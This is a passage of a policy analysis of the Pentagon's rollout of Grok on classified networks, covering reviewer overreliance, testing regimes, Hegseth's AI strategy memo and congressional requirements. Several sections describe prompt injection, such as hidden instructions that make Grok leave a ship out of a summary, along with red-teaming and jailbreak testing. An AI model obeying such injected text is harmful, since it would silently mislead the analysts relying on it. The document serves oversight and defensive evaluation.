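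Reviewers who are too suspicious reject right answers along with wrong ones. In the reviewer example, suppose a very wary team catches 80% of the 50 wrong answers but also rejects 10% of the 950 right ones. It lets 10 errors through, 10 fewer than reviewers who miss 20 and reject nothing that is right, but it throws away 95 right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

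For a list of proposed targets, accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, because planners can often strike a valid target the next day but can't undo a strike on a school. For a warning that missiles are on their way, rejecting a right answer could be the worse mistake. Neither error matters enough in a draft memo to justify much checking. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on the task, and an officer might give the same chatbot all three in one afternoon.

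### Which remedies work?

Training is the most popular remedy and probably the easiest to overrate. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of it and still did worse when the advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest a further risk with very short courses. If people with a little knowledge of AI trust it most, an hour's introduction could make a wary sergeant overconfident. Their study compared different people rather than following the same ones through a course, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason to prefer training in which users watch the model fail at their own job.

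Better evidence supports showing uncertainty. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect.

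Expressions of doubt help only if they show readers which answers to check. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't do this, and people soon stop noticing it. The Pentagon would need to know how closely Grok's expressed confidence matches its accuracy on military questions, and then adjust the wording or display accordingly. Otherwise, a "high confidence" label could make wrong answers more persuasive.

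Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and two similar methods, including a delay before the answer appeared, on 199 people. Together the methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a Pentagon office that judged its software by user satisfaction would be inclined to remove them.

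Deciding first can also reduce accuracy, because it makes people less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer apparently made them more attached to it.

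The method suits some military tasks better than others. An analyst can decide whether a building is still a barracks before she reads Grok's answer, and the extra minutes matter little compared with the harm a mistake could cause. But if she wants a summary of several hundred intercepted reports, forming her own view first would mean reading them all, and she would no longer need the summary. She could instead read a random sample of the reports and compare them with Grok's summary.

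Checking results afterwards, as Lewis proposes, would show whether any of this was working. After a strike, investigators can compare the model's output and the reviewers' conclusions about the target with what was there. For office work, supervisors could insert known errors into a small share of the model's answers and count how many the staff catch, as long as someone removes the rest before they affect a decision. If staff caught only 30%, the office could try a different display or a lighter workload and measure again.

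## Who checks a model before it reaches a classified network

An office can insert known errors into Grok's answers to see how many its staff catch, but by then it already depends on the model. The January argument also assumes that the Pentagon's own checks before Grok reaches a classified network will not make up for what xAI has missed. "Testing" can mean at least three procedures, and the Pentagon could do one of them thoroughly while skipping the others.

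### Authorization, evaluation and red-teaming

A security authorization settles whether a system is protected well enough for a particular network. Specialists work through a list of controls, such as who can log in, how the servers encrypt their files and who reads the logs. A senior official then signs to accept whatever risk remains. Test and evaluation measures how well the system does a particular job, usually with tasks whose answers the testers know. Red-teaming is an attempt to make the system fail.

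The foreign navy's supply ship shows how little these checks overlap.

| Check | What the checkers do | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | Inspect logins, encryption, logs and connections | Only cleared people can open the report about the ship |
| Test and evaluation | Give the model ordinary reports and mark its summaries | It gets the sailing date wrong in 2% of summaries |
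| Red-teaming | Plant hidden instructions and keep changing the wording | One wording makes it leave the ship out |

Grok could meet every security control for JWICS, including encryption and complete logging, and still leave a ship out of a summary.

Authorization mostly covers the systems around the model, such as servers and logins. It still matters, because tight permissions stop a tricked model from opening other people's files. But when xAI delivers a new version, these systems stay the same, so most of the old paperwork remains accurate even if the model behaves quite differently. In xAI's own tests, for example, Grok 4.20 was much easier to trick with injected instructions than Grok 4.1.

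How much evaluation is enough depends on how rare the errors have to be. A model that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 independent test questions right in a row:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A run of 300 correct answers is fairly good evidence that a model's error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers in minutes, but a person has to compare intelligence summaries with the originals. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 summaries take 1,000 hours, or a month's work for six or seven people. The Pentagon can easily afford that. Finding test reports that resemble the real ones is harder, and the resemblance matters because a model that summarises shipping reports well may do badly with radar data.

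The same arithmetic doesn't work for red-teaming, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. A red team that gives up after a week has learned only that the model withstood that team for a week. Measuring the resources a successful attack required, as FAR.AI did for jailbreaks, is more informative.

### The strategy memo of 9 January

Hegseth signed his AI strategy, a Department of War memo, three days before he spoke at Starbase. In it, he tells the chief digital and AI officer to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He also wants leading models available to all three million personnel "at all classification levels", so the deadline seems to cover SIPRNet and JWICS as well as unclassified networks.

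A short deadline has a security advantage, because monthly deliveries would bring fixes to the classified copies of Grok much sooner. Hegseth instead argues that models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". That may be true on average, but the jump in xAI's injection figures is a warning that a newer model can be worse at resisting injection, the attack that matters most here, and thirty days leaves little time to check for that.

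The memo mentions test and evaluation once, listing it with data-sharing rules, security authorizations and contracting as "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Hegseth doesn't order anyone to red-team a model, set a minimum test or name an official who could stop a model that failed one.

He wants faster "reciprocity" for authorizations, in which one office accepts another's approval. This avoids a lot of needless repetition when two offices run the same software in the same way. But the harm a language model could do depends on which files it can open, and that may differ greatly between the two offices.

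The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements. The memo places the board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who also receives the monthly reports on how fast the AI projects are moving. If the board lacks the power to remove an obstacle, it can take the matter to the deputy secretary, according to Air University.

Hegseth ordered one kind of test for the models themselves. He gave the chief digital and AI officer 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". If these include questions about Elon Musk, they might detect a model that looks up Musk's opinions before giving its own. But a neutral model can still follow instructions in hidden text.

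Once a capability is in use, its future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects their missions. Usage is easier to count than mission effects. But an analyst who never learns that the ship is missing from her summary will keep using the model and may recommend it to colleagues, so the fault won't show up in usage figures.

Hegseth writes in his memo that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". This is easy to accept for travel claims but needs an argument for target lists, and he offers little beyond the general point that military AI is a race.

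Hegseth's memo did not repeal the existing test rules, and its classified annex may contain more about safeguards. Grok launched on GenAI.mil 252 days after xAI agreed to join, a far longer wait than the 30-day target suggests. Officials may have spent part of that time testing, but ChatGPT had a similar wait, so contracts and installation could explain the delay just as well.

The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had until 8 July to add an "any lawful use" clause to AI contracts. The clause governs what the Pentagon may do with a model, so it doesn't rule out tests or technical safeguards. However, a vendor's usage policy might provide another check against unwise uses, and the memo calls for models without policies "that may limit lawful military applications". Without those policies, more depends on the Pentagon's own checks.

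### What the memo changed

Rapid AI adoption was already official policy before the memo, which Defense One counted as the third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. The Biden administration's 2023 version also pushed for quick adoption of commercial models. The larger change was to the rules that were supposed to accompany faster adoption.

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A 2021 memo and a later "implementation pathway" set out how to put such principles into practice, and the Department of the Air Force lists both among its AI guidance. The reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. A general chatbot never fitted this very well because nobody can list everything that three million people will ask it, but a cautious official could still cite the principle.

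In January 2026, Hegseth told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all the department's AI guidance into line with his memo. The order doesn't cover rules issued outside the department, such as the Biden White House's 2024 framework for AI in national security. The Trump administration had not rescinded that framework as of December 2025, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

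### Independent tests and useful guardrails

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had argued months earlier that the Pentagon was dropping independent assessment, referring to the contracts that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won in July 2025. In remarks the institute republished, she said that proper test and evaluation usually takes much longer than the timescale of those awards. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office of its director of operational test and evaluation.

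Khlaaf thought that all four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for systems that support critical military work. She said that an outside assessment has long been a core requirement for such systems because it checks the maker's claims and shows that nobody has compromised any part of the product. She accepted that research and experiments might not need one. But the Pentagon had referred to "critical national security challenges" in its announcement, which suggests that it planned more than experiments.

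The halved office mainly oversees large weapons programmes and might never have tested a chatbot, so the cut is weaker evidence than it seems. Her point about independence is stronger, and the January memo made it more pressing. xAI no longer publishes injection results. At the Pentagon, the chief digital and AI officer must set benchmarks for the models and report monthly on how quickly the department deploys AI. He can still test honestly, but a failed test would worsen his own deployment figures.

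Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant defense secretary for cyber policy, made a case that Hegseth might find easier to accept. In *Military AI needs guardrails* (Defense One, September 2025), she agreed that some civilian limits, such as discouraging users from killing people, make no sense for an armed force. She objected to removing limits without replacing them with military ones.

Eoyang gave several examples of what the military would want a model to refuse or report. Chinese hackers have got into American systems with stolen logins, and one of them could use a model while posing as a legitimate user. A disgruntled service member might ask for a plan to evade security and sell secrets. She noted that Edward Snowden needed years to learn the National Security Agency's systems, but a model trained on network designs could show a novice the security gaps much faster. She also imagined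 someone on watch over nuclear weapons whose chatbot conversations had persuaded him that the world was a simulation.

Ordinary authorization would miss most of this, because each of these people has a valid login, or appears to. A model that recognised a suspicious pattern of requests could raise an alarm. Eoyang did not settle when it should alert a user's commander. That choice is difficult because if people expect their questions to reach the chain of command, some will go back to a personal chatbot, where the Pentagon can't protect them.

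Her examples give red teams specific things to try. They also make it harder to assess the reported removal of ordinary safeguards from the military's unclassified models, which may have been the sensible adjustment she recommended or the mistake she warned about, depending on what replaced the safeguards.

### The senators' letters and the Pentagon's assurances

In a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff on 9 February, six Democratic senators asked Hegseth for a comparison of Grok with other models. They also asked what restrictions the Pentagon placed on AI, how it would protect service members' personal data, and whether X or any other outside party would see the prompts, answers and logs. SpaceX had just acquired xAI, so they asked how the Pentagon would deal with an existing defence contractor gaining access to that material.

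The separation of SIPRNet and JWICS largely answers that last question for classified work, but not for GenAI.mil. The senators set a deadline of 2 March for answers. A defense official confirmed xAI's agreement for classified systems a week earlier, on 23 February.

In her letter of 15 March, Elizabeth Warren asked about security in more detail. She requested the agreement and the department's communications with Musk and xAI about it. She asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, the GSA and the department's own former chief of responsible AI. She also asked about leaks, cyberattacks and any plans to put Grok into critical operational systems, and what would stop Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions" if such plans existed.

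Her last question was whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation, as she said it typically does with everything else it buys. She asked for answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as possible. If she received a reply, it evidently didn't satisfy her, because her office was still complaining in July about the lack of meaningful information on contractual guardrails. It is unclear what, if anything, the Pentagon told the other six.

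The Pentagon's brief public assurances cover the law, clearances and security in general, but they don't include a test that Grok had to pass, a maximum error rate or the name of anyone outside the programme who checked it. At Starbase, Hegseth said that responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities", which the department would use "securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". In the memo, he allows the release of data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines", and describes the project for office agents as "rapid and secure".

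### What Congress requires

Congress ordered several checks before Hegseth signed the memo. They are in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them because they are statutory. The two most relevant sections cover AI security (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025) and the assessment of models (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025).

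| Deadline | What the Pentagon has to produce | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | A team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | A department-wide security policy for AI | 1512 |
| 31 August 2026 | A report to Congress on its AI security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Lead offices for different uses of AI | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | A standard framework for assessing models | 1533 |
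| 1 January 2028 | Completed assessments of all major AI systems | 1533 |

The security policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring. Congress didn't name data poisoning, though the reference to tampering may cover poisoning during training, and the standards must address "corruption" of AI systems. An official could still comply with the list and overlook false reports in a searchable archive.

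The security report was due on the day Grok went live on GenAI.mil. It had to identify gaps in the Pentagon's defences and assess both approved tools and unauthorised AI software. That assessment ought to cover cases like the Accenture contractor's agent. By law, the Pentagon must send the report to the two armed services committees, but it doesn't have to publish it.

Section 1533 comes closest to the evaluation critics want. Its framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation of how developers built a model, and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon may also use assessments by other agencies, so in principle the NSA's and GSA's work on Grok could count towards it.

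The timetable for the assessments is much less impressive. By January 2028, Grok will have been on GenAI.mil for 16 months, and nearly two years will have passed since the agreement for classified systems. If the Pentagon does install new models within 30 days of release, the version it assesses may be out of service before the results arrive. The assessments can improve later decisions, but they can't have been a condition for admitting Grok.

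The definition of a "major" system also leaves a gap. A major system must have at least 500 users a year and be connected to something whose compromise would cause serious harm. GenAI.mil had more than 1.6 million users by June, according to the War Department, and Maven has over 100,000, so both should qualify. A copy of Grok inside a Special Access Program with 300 users might not, if the Pentagon treats it as a separate system, although the secrets there are among its most sensitive.

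The law also puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of the assessment team. In a sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, who was named to that post in January, praised Grok's part in the strikes on Iran. Lawfare suggested that the framework could focus less on safety in practice than the law's wording implies. It saw more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity, which Hegseth includes in his definition of responsible AI.

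Other sections apply to vendors and intelligence agencies. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) summarises an order for a security framework for AI the Pentagon buys, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits. The lawyer Matthew Ferraro called this "an important first". It could eventually require xAI to meet set security standards, regardless of how many staff it has.

Congress required testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. This provision is the closest to the situation on JWICS, but whether it covers a special government version of Grok may depend on how officials read "publicly available".

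### The unfinished bill for 2027

Congress may add more checks in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate text.

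A House subcommittee's draft from May would have written Hegseth's 30-day target into law and added some safeguards his memo lacks. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the process for deploying models quickly includes adversarial testing (red-teaming), supply chain checks, and a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. House members may have changed these provisions before the July vote.

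The registry would help establish which version of Grok is running where, which outsiders can't determine today. But the draft requires the Pentagon to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize and deploy a model, not how many faults the evaluators found. The annual report to Congress would cover progress towards the 30-day goal, and an office that reports only its speed has a reason to keep adversarial testing short.

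Another part of the draft would create a central system for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. Contractors who reported in good faith could not lose work because of the report itself. This protection would address one likely reason for the alleged silence at Accenture. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before it continued using the AI system.

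The draft would also update the rules on autonomous weapons and add new ones for AI that supports decisions about force, including "target development". Maven would fall under those rules even though a person makes the final decision. The Pentagon would have a year to write them and would not have to suspend anything in the meantime.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on the rules for using force. Its version would put the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment, required tests and a list of prohibited uses. The committee also wants security standards for AI agents and a study of how reliance on AI affects essential military skills. It would also have the Pentagon build a system for using agents "at scale and speed", so it is not trying to stop rapid adoption.

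### What auditors have examined and what is still secret

In June 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing the status of unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. The review could be relevant here, but it isn't an audit of Grok. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a two-page notice to officials, names neither Grok nor GenAI.mil.

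Two of those reports are about quantum technology. One of the others, from November 2024, examined how the chief digital and AI office governs and buys AI. It still had open recommendations 19 months later, which suggests that the Pentagon's controls had known weaknesses before Grok arrived. But the notice doesn't describe those recommendations, and they may be minor.

The two remaining reports are classified. One covers language technology in the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, and the other covers the integration of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The inspector general issued the Maven report on 10 February, 13 days before the news of xAI's classified agreement, so it is unlikely to contain a test of Grok inside Maven. The Government Accountability Office's test of Grok concerned help with terrorist attacks, not work on classified networks.

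The NSA's 2024 review of Grok and the annex to Hegseth's memo are also classified. The public has no test results for the government version, no account of any red-team attack on it, and no statement of which files the classified copies are allowed to open. The Pentagon also hasn't said publicly whether anyone used the Barrier Removal Board to speed Grok's approval.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of attacks that worked on Grok would be very useful to an adversary. The Pentagon may also have tested the model well without announcing it. But the premise that the Pentagon's controls won't make up for xAI's weaknesses is hard to dismiss while the main public order on the subject treats testing as an obstacle. Confirming that people outside the programme had tested the classified version, and that it had passed, would give an adversary almost nothing.
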